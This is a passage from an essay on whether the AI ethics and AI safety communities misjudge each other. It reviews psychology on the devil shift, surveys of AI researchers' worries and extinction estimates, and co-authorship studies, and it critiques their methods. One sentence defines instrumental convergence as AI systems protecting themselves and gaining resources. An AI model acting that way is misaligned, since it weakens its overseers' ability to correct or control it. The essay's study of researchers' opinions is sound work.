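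At Lake Tahoe, participants wrongly questioned their opponents' motives and reasonableness, but the evidence that they overestimated their opponents' power was mixed. Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with bad guys*, found a similar pattern in Switzerland. They interviewed representatives of parties, interest groups, public agencies and other bodies about the country's nine most important policy processes between 2001 and 2006. In seven of the nine, organisations saw their opponents' beliefs as further from their own than they really were, by 0.21 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, they overestimated their opponents' power in none of the nine and underestimated it in three.

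The way Fischer and colleagues measured distance probably accounts for some of the exaggeration. They measured actual distance by comparing how satisfied two organisations were with the outcome, on a graded scale, but measured perceived distance with a question that allowed only "convergent", "divergent" or neutral. If two organisations are 0.45 apart and one reasonably calls their preferences divergent, that answer counts as a distance of 1, so the organisation appears to have more than doubled the gap. Fischer and colleagues also used answers to this question to decide who belonged to opposing coalitions, so they had partly selected pairs that reported being far apart.

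Research on climate and energy policy has focused on how people misjudge power. For *The Devil Shift and Brokerage Roles*, Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila surveyed the main organisations in climate policy in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Japan. In all four countries, organisations tended to overestimate the influence of an opponent that stood between them and other opponents they had no contact with. Gronow and colleagues also point out that people may exaggerate the influence of their allies, known as the angel shift, and that the two errors can cancel out in an average. For *The Space Between*, Katz surveyed participants in New York's fracking dispute and measured how much they exaggerated the influence of both allies and opponents.

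The word "devil" may overstate the malice people see in their opponents. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that people are more likely to consider opponents unintelligent than immoral, which is closer to naive realism.

In AI policy, the devil shift would lead the ethics and safety communities to overestimate each other's influence over legislation. Based on the climate study, an ethics researcher might especially exaggerate the power of a large funder that is her only link to many safety organisations. But the safety community may have real power through grants and jobs inside AI companies, so calling it powerful is not necessarily a mistake. To identify exaggeration, researchers would need a common measure of influence, such as how often everyone involved in a bill names each organisation as influential. The Swiss and Lake Tahoe results give more reason to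 expect mistakes about beliefs and motives than about power.

### Horizontal hostility

Two groups may also dislike each other because they are similar. In 1999 White and Langer described a pattern they called horizontal hostility, in which members of a minority group judge a similar but more mainstream group relatively harshly. Vegans and vegetarians are the standard example. Because the two groups look much alike next to people who eat meat, a vegan who wants to keep her group distinct has a reason to stress how it differs from vegetarians. Vegetarians have less reason to do the same, so the hostility is mainly from vegans toward vegetarians.

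White, Schmitt and Langer, in *Horizontal Hostility*, found the same pattern among members of small political parties in Greece. They then tested whether the presence of a majority contributes to it. When they drew attention to the mainstream, vegans became more negative about vegetarians, while vegetarians became more positive about vegans. In another study, drawing attention to the mainstream also made Dartmouth College students judge a similar, more mainstream college more harshly. Reminding them of a minority identity that both colleges shared made them judge it more kindly.

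The word "hostility" can mislead, because it may mean only a lack of favour. In another of White's studies, described by Harvard Magazine, lesbians and gay men judged an artist's portfolio. They gave it an average score of 5.9 when the artist was lesbian or gay, 5.2 when bisexual and 5.0 when heterosexual. They rated the bisexual artist, who belonged to a similar minority, only slightly higher than the heterosexual one, but not more harshly.

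AI ethics and AI safety resemble such a pair in some ways. Both are small parts of AI research, and both criticise how companies develop the technology. Safety researchers have teams inside the leading AI companies, which arguably makes their community the more mainstream one. The theory would then predict that ethics researchers judge safety researchers more harshly than the reverse, especially after a reminder of how large the rest of the industry is. But AI ethics is the more mainstream field if measured by established conferences and university departments, which would reverse the prediction. Researchers would have to decide which community is more mainstream before collecting data, or they could fit the theory to almost any result. Even if the prediction held, the theory would explain only affective polarization, not mistaken beliefs about the other community's views.

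### From voters and students to AI researchers

None of these studies sampled AI researchers, so all the predictions above about the two communities rest on analogy, including those that seem to fit the public quarrel.

AI researchers probably misjudge each other less than voters do. The two communities are small, some people belong to both, and many members have probably met. Researchers also publish papers and essays, so their views are easier to find than those of an average Republican or Democrat.

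But hearing the other side's arguments may not be enough to prevent misjudgment. The pro-choice campaigners had presumably heard many pro-life arguments, yet they perceived more disagreement than students did. The Swiss interviewees were professionals who negotiated with their opponents. In *Extremism, Power, and the Imagined Basis of Social Conflict*, Keltner and Robinson also report exaggerated disagreement in several disputes, including one over whether students should read the Western canon, the traditional list of great books. That dispute is more like a disagreement between research communities than an election is.

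People can also overestimate how much they know. *The illusion of information adequacy* found that participants who lacked half the relevant information still assumed they had enough to make a decision. An AI researcher who has read three of the other community's papers may likewise feel well informed.

Technical papers are also a poor guide to what their authors value. A paper on interpretability describes a method for studying a model and usually has no reason to mention discrimination, just as an audit of a hiring system has no reason to mention extinction. A reader who takes these omissions as indifference will misread the authors' motives, however carefully she reads. This mistake may carry over to AI researchers more easily than errors that depend on party loyalty, because it requires only that two groups work on different problems and infer each other's motives from their choice of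 topic.

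## What do AI researchers think about present harms and catastrophic risks?

Most surveys of AI experts sample AI researchers in general, many of whom belong to neither the AI ethics nor the AI safety community, so they can't measure the actual gap between the two. They can still show whether each community's main concern is widespread in the field, and how much the answer depends on the question asked.

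### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint site, and they analysed 4,260 responses. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

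One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. These are some of the categories:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
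| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

No single worry dominated, and neither community's best-known concern was among the most common. Among thousands of respondents, about 167 mentioned bias and about 126 mentioned existential risk.

Some groups within the sample differed more. Women were twice as likely as men to mention bias (8% against 4%), so about 6% of a sample with equal numbers of each would have mentioned it. Answers also varied with beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%).

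O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure as a corrective to the safety community's focus on speculative dangers. The figure does show that few researchers think of extinction first. But it doesn't measure how many take extinction seriously, because respondents were asked for only one worry. If 3.4% meant that researchers dismiss existential risk, the 4.5% figure for bias would mean that they dismiss bias too.

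The order of the list also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They counted existential risk separately from alignment and control, although loss of control is central to most arguments that AI could cause extinction. Together the two would make up as much as 7.4% of answers, slightly more than jobs. Adding worries about advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) would bring the total to as much as 10.4%, compared with up to 12.3% for bias, privacy and inequality combined. These totals are upper limits because one answer could fall into several categories. Grouped this way, the two communities' concerns are about equally common, though other groupings would be just as defensible.

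In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says she did most of the sorting of answers herself and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. She points out that more people worried about control or alignment than about extinction itself, and that few of those who wrote about misuse gave a specific case. The largest category, malicious use, therefore doesn't clearly belong to either community. It could mean harassment with fake images or an attack with an engineered virus.

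But when the same respondents ticked possible harms on a ready-made list, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In their open answers, with no list to prompt them, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 1.1% training data.

Researchers can worry about AI without being pessimistic about it as a whole. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

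O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire (7,595 people). Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, and people interested in AI's social effects were probably more willing to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection.

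### Worth worrying about, but overstated

Many more researchers support concern about catastrophic risk when asked only whether researchers should be concerned about it at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, recruited mainly from authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated".

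These percentages add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention even if people exaggerate it. But a safety advocate could mislead readers by quoting only the 77%, as could a critic by quoting only the 43%, even though both figures are accurate.

Field also reported average ratings by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

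| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

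Safety researchers and other academics were 1.7 points apart on whether people overstate the risks, but only 0.8 apart on whether researchers should be concerned. They barely differed on whether safety work is a waste of time. They seem to disagree more about the size of the danger than about whether anyone should work on it.

This pattern rests on very few safety researchers. They made up about 9% of the sample of 111, or about ten people. There may have been only seven, because all nine of their published averages are whole numbers divided by seven, as they would be if seven people had rated the statements. Most of them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field attended. The other academics cannot stand in for the ethics community, because Field did not ask whether they worked on present harms.

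Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophic risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Many respondents knew little about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people may also be more likely to read about the subject. When Field gave respondents a short text to read, in some cases a warning about AI, their opinions hardly changed. These results are only weak evidence that ignorance explains the disagreement, though naive realism makes that explanation tempting.

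### A 5% chance of extinction

The best-known figure in the debate comes from an older survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16%.

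Grace and colleagues asked other randomly chosen groups slightly different questions. When they limited the period to the next 100 years, the median was still 5%. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents may have given a higher estimate because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

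Many respondents worried about both extinction and other harms. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for false information, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality. In another question, which nearly everyone answered, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction. So at least four in ten respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and also gave these long-run outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

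A question about research priorities came closer to testing whether researchers see the two communities' work as competing. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which they defined as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. For half the respondents, they added work on bias and fairness to their examples of safety research. About 70% wanted safety research to be prioritised more, and the extra example made no significant difference. This is mild evidence that AI researchers in general don't see work on bias as a rival to safety research. But the original examples already included interpretability and policy research, so adding another may not have changed how respondents understood the term.

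Just over half of the respondents called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Their views fall between those of critics who consider alignment a fantasy and safety researchers who consider it urgent.

Grace and colleagues also asked a few questions about other people's views. About 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. This shows that AI researchers often attribute worry about AI to ignorance, just as some safety researchers attribute a lack of worry to ignorance. It doesn't measure a perceived gap, because respondents didn't have to guess another group's average answer.

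### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", criticized AI Impacts for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Ethics researchers who had published at the six chosen venues could still take part, and Mitchell herself received an invitation, which she ignored. Adding the two conferences might not have changed the overall averages much, because they are far smaller than NeurIPS. But it would have let AI Impacts compare the answers of people who publish there with everyone else's, which nobody can do with the existing data.

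Other critics objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that respondents had to assume for some of them that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether researchers take existential risk seriously, and that she had also written about the arguments against it.

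If many people refused for Dietterich's reasons, the 15% who responded would be more open to the idea of existential risk than the field as a whole. To prevent this, Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in their invitations. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes a large distortion less likely, but researchers who are sceptical about extinction may still be less willing to answer than colleagues with the same job and background.

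### Surveys since 2025

AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and researchers' opinions may have changed with it. Their forecasts have changed quickly before. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but in the 2023 survey that year was 2047. The median probability of extinction stayed at 5%, so people can expect advanced AI much sooner without becoming more worried about it. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but the *FAQ* on its methods lists those results only as "coming soon".

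The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The specialists assessed 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to misalignment, over three rounds between September and November 2025.

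The experts disagreed about which three risks concerned them most. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), centralisation of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). They also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these estimates aren't comparable with the 5% for extinction.

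Many of these possible catastrophes would grow out of present harms. Assuming governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for environmental harm, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 9% for misalignment. These small differences mean little, partly because each expert rated only the risks in their own field. People worried about inequality and people worried about misaligned AI may both be worried about a catastrophe.

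The experts are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Some volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such volunteers may be unusually worried about AI risk. The sample included people who work on AI ethics and people who work on technical and policy questions, but the published results don't compare them.

### How the question shapes the answer

People who name their greatest worry about AI are ranking one danger above the others. If they agree that researchers should be concerned about a danger, they are saying only that it is serious enough to merit concern, which they can say of many dangers at once. An estimate of a danger's probability is a forecast, and it doesn't show how much people care about the outcome or how much they think anyone can do about it.

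One researcher's opinions could support each of the headlines that these surveys produced. For example, a researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5%, worry most about misinformation and find most newspaper stories about killer machines silly. O'Donovan and colleagues would have counted her among the 97% who did not name existential risk. She could have agreed with both of Field's statements, and her estimate would have matched the median in the AI Impacts survey.

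Small changes in wording can alter a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The answers were 2047 and 2116, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. The format in which people give a probability can matter even more. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 study in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The participants were college graduates, and Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may make them less suggestible.

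Survey answers can depend on who is asked as well as on the question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put almost the same extinction question to 89 people at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. People who attended were probably already interested in the subject, and Kestin and Soares also told them to assume that AI companies would face little interference. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the audience, that assumption, or any change in opinion since 2023.

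### The actual gap remains unmeasured

A median for the whole field reveals little about two small communities within it. In the AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or less, while one in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The gap between the communities is large if most ethics researchers are in the first group and most safety researchers are in the second, but small if both communities are spread across the whole range. The published results are consistent with either possibility because Grace and colleagues did not record which community each respondent belonged to. AE Studio, a technology company, has surveyed alignment researchers directly, but most surveys of AI experts don't identify which respondents are alignment researchers.

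A study of the two communities would also have to separate people's own views from their guesses about others' views, which are easy to confuse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The average prediction was 23%. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, its report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after readers complained. In a study of false polarization, the same mistake would mean using guesses about a community's views to measure the actual gap between the communities instead of the perceived gap.

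The result would also depend on which question researchers asked. If Field's few safety researchers are typical, the two communities may be fairly close on whether catastrophic risks deserve research and much further apart on how serious those risks are. They might be furthest apart on which harm should come first. Researchers therefore need to use exactly the same wording when they ask people for their own views and for their guesses about the other community's views. If they asked safety researchers whether present harms matter, but asked ethics researchers whether the safety community puts present harms first, even accurate guesses would look like false polarization.

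## How much contact do the two communities have, and do they misjudge each other?

Two teams have used published papers to study how much contact the AI ethics and AI safety communities have, but researchers have not yet measured how far apart the communities' views are. Contact matters because people who rarely deal with the other community have fewer chances to discover that they have misjudged it. Bristow and colleagues observe that the two communities have often not interacted substantively, and think this can lead people to talk past one another.

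### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the largest conferences on machine learning and language processing. They compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to screen the title and abstract of each paper that matched a keyword, and kept the 6,442 that were mainly about safety or ethics.

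They labelled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they recorded a tie between any two who had written a paper together.

They found that 83.1% of the ties joined authors in the same field. Of the ties that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. If authors had ignored field when choosing partners, about half of the ties would still have stayed within one field, because the two fields are similar in size. The observed share is well above half, so the sizes of the fields alone don't explain the separation.

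But the same paper also gives these counts, which fit poorly with the idea of two closed groups:

| Label | Papers | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Just over half of the authors are mixed, but the calculation of ties seems to leave them out. The three percentages match exactly if 46.9% of ties joined two safety authors, 36.2% joined two ethics authors and 16.9% joined one of each. Those shares add up to 100%, which leaves none for ties involving mixed authors.

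Roytburg and Miller almost certainly assigned each mixed author to one side, although the paper doesn't explain how. If they had left the mixed authors out, every tie would have stayed within one field and the figure would have been 100%, because any paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author together would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as ties between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but many of these authors must only have leaned towards one field.

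The method also produces some of the separation itself. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them in the network and also makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this effect, so the comparison can't correct for it. They could have avoided the problem by labelling each pair of co-authors using only papers the two didn't write together.

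The mixed label may instead exaggerate how many people work in both fields. The safety keywords include "interpretability", "testing" and "validation", which an ethics paper might easily contain. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the false positive rate was 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but a single stray keyword could still cause a safety paper to be labelled mixed. The 51% therefore doesn't mean that half of these researchers belong to both communities.

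### A few well-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between people in the two fields. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of these connections to 5% of papers, but the figures in their results table are for authors, and there 88.1% of the chains ran through the best-connected 5%.

This concentration has little to do with the divide between ethics and safety. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, 86.4% of the chains between the two groups still ran through the top 5% of authors. A few prolific people connect most research networks. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, mapped the researchers behind 200 AI safety papers and found that a small number with several affiliations connected that field too.

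Roytburg and Miller also measure the share of author pairs connected by a co-authorship chain of a given length. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart.

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one ethics author and one safety author are connected. Roytburg and Miller would expect 21.5% if the labels were random, and they take the gap as further evidence of a schism. But at five and seven steps, ethics authors are easier to reach from the safety field than from their own. They look more like many small groups with few links between them than like a closed camp.

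Some of them may also have no part in the public quarrel. A third of the 6,442 papers came from language-processing conferences, where a paper on detecting hate speech would count as ethics. The analysis leaves out preprints, which safety researchers rely on heavily. It also doesn't compare the two communities with other pairs of specialisms. Researchers in robotics and machine translation probably seldom write papers together either, even though there is no schism between them.

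### What papers contain about the other field

People can engage with another field's work without writing papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers to see how each field treats the other. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those published by FAccT and AIES since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers, which included preprints, came from a collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

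A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions. The integration score measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gave four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
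| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

(The total is 3,536 because the full text of 19 papers was not available.)

A coexisting paper mentions the other field's concerns alongside its own but doesn't discuss that field's positions. A bridging paper might take a safety method, such as training a model on human feedback, and examine whose values the feedback represents. A confrontational paper rejects the other field's approach, for example by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI assume a competence that today's systems often lack. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, while safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers and about two thirds of the coexisting ones.

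The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged don't necessarily show that researchers shun each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they measure it by low scores, and a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never do, and many of these may simply be about something else.

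The papers' topics support this reading. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. None of the bridging or confrontational papers did. Papers about values were much more likely to engage with the other field. Moral reasoning came up in about 30% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, but in 10% of the disengaged ones.

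Disengaged papers can address the same problems as the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how benchmarks mislead and how people misuse AI. An ethics paper that uses a safety researcher's technique and cites it in passing would still count as disengaged. A study of how often researchers avoid the other field would have to look only at papers where that field is clearly relevant, such as those that rank AI risks or recommend laws.

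The counts of the rarer modes are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the second pair isn't an independent check. The model had classed only 100 of the 272 papers as disengaged. That sample is too small to rule out a 2% error rate among all the papers it classed as disengaged, which would move about 67 papers into the other modes, more than the total number of bridging papers.

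Even with that uncertainty, each community's research papers contain very little about the other and almost no open hostility toward it. The hostile material is mostly in posts, letters and newspaper articles, which the dataset doesn't cover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that disengagement allows caricatures of both communities to survive. That is plausible, but we can't tell from papers what their readers believe about each other.

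### Researchers who do meet

Interviews give more direct evidence of what people believe. For *Studying People to Study AI*, a Canadian team surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them about the use of human participants in AI research. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which people from both communities attend.

The team grouped respondents by discipline instead of by community. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than governance researchers did, and less often than sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. But 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area.

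The survey also asked people to rate four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Respondents overall placed both among the higher risks, and the disciplines barely differed in how severe they rated the risks, though governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent. These results hint at a small actual gap, but a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. Discipline is also a poor stand-in for community, since a technical researcher may work on fairness.

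Interviewees complained more about access than about disagreement. One philosopher said the two communities' "methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and described how hard it was to find experts on the human side of AI. A governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference, and a sociotechnical researcher thought the conference's attempts to bring people together had been superficial.

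These interviewees don't appear to have an exaggerated view of the other side's goals. But they are also among the people least likely to have one, because they chose to attend a joint conference and then volunteered for an interview about research methods.

### How well alignment researchers know their own community

One survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), has directly compared what people in the safety community think with what they believe others in it think. About 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through a post on the web forum LessWrong, rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then rated the same statements according to what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop all work at AE Studio, which does alignment research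 itself.

They were good at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected the most enthusiasm for testing models and for interpretability, and the least for theoretical work. On several broader questions they were wrong:

| Topic | Respondents' own views | Their guess about the community |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
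| Alignment work and making AI more capable | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Involving more disciplines | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |
| Making real progress on alignment before AGI | More hopeful | Less hopeful |

Respondents also overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much it valued hard work and people skills.

These errors are closer to pluralistic ignorance than to the false consensus effect, to which Berg and colleagues compare them, because the researchers mostly held one view and assumed that their colleagues held another. They also imagined colleagues who fit the stereotype of a safety researcher better than the real ones did: gloomy, in awe of intelligence, uninterested in other fields and convinced that AGI is imminent.

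Researchers may know their colleagues' research priorities better because papers, job advertisements and grants show them. People seldom have to publish a view on whether their field should involve more disciplines, so a few outspoken colleagues can easily shape the impression of what most colleagues think. This would fit the idea that people misjudge groups because they hear mostly from the loudest members.

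The errors may be smaller than they look, because the respondents may differ from the community they were describing. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. If senior researchers expected AGI sooner but didn't take the survey, the guesses about the whole community could have been right. Respondents may also have interpreted the second question differently. Someone who thinks 60% of the community strongly agrees and 40% strongly disagrees has no obvious way to show that with one point on the scale. Berg and colleagues suggest asking people to predict the full spread of answers next time.

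The survey had no questions about the ethics community, so it can't measure a perceived gap between the two communities. But misjudging one's own side can create false polarization, as it partly did in the Howard Beach study. Suppose a safety researcher knows how much ethics researchers want to involve other disciplines, but underestimates how much her own colleagues want it. If ethics researchers want it more than her colleagues do, she will think the two communities are further apart than they are.

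### A field predicts itself

The best model for a study of both communities is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in May and June 2022 whether they agreed with about 30 contested statements and what percentage of the field they thought would agree. They defined the field as everyone who had published at least two papers at its main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who met this definition, 327 responded.

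| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Anonymous peer review is worth restricting early publication | 63% | 51% |

Respondents' largest error in the survey was about scaling. They greatly overestimated support for a view that dominated public discussion. They correctly predicted a fairly even split on whether AGI should be a priority for the field, and 58% agreed that it should.

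Some of this accuracy may be accidental. On the four statements above, the true figures range from 17% to 63%, but the average predictions are all between 47% and 51%. People who have no idea may choose the middle, which will make them look well informed whenever opinion is evenly divided. A study of the two AI communities would therefore need some statements that nearly everyone accepts or rejects.

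Greater confidence did not indicate greater accuracy either. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average, but their errors were significantly larger only than those of slightly confident respondents.

The survey also casts doubt on the claim that only privileged people worry about AI catastrophe. Thirty-six percent of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The share was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority.

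No published study appears to have asked the AI ethics and AI safety communities to predict each other's answers, so the claim that they overestimate the gap between them is untested. Michael and colleagues asked people to predict the answers of the whole field, so they could not measure how one group within it saw another. Field surveyed both safety researchers and other AI experts, but asked only for their own beliefs.

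### A study that could settle it

Such a study would need a list of people to invite, so that the most outspoken members don't select themselves. Researchers could start with the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected and invite everyone who has written at least two of the ethics papers or two of the safety papers in recent years. They would have to add advocates and policy staff from a list of organisations, because many people in both communities don't publish research.

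The survey should classify people not only by their publications but also by how strongly they say they identify with each community, and it should let them choose both. People who choose both should form a third group. Excluding them would probably make the actual gap look wider, since they are likely to hold intermediate views, and assigning them to a side would hide the overlap. The researchers should publish their rule for classifying people before they collect data, then report whether a different rule changes the result.

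The study would also need many more people than Field's. If respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30 points, surveying 200 people from each community would give a margin of error of about 6 points either way on the actual gap. Field seems to have had seven safety researchers, and with seven people from each community the margin would be more than 30 points. Roytburg and Miller counted 4,564 authors with two or more papers across both fields, so getting 400 answers would require about 9% of them to respond. Michael and colleagues had a response rate of about 5%, so the organisers would probably need well-known people from both communities to send the invitations.

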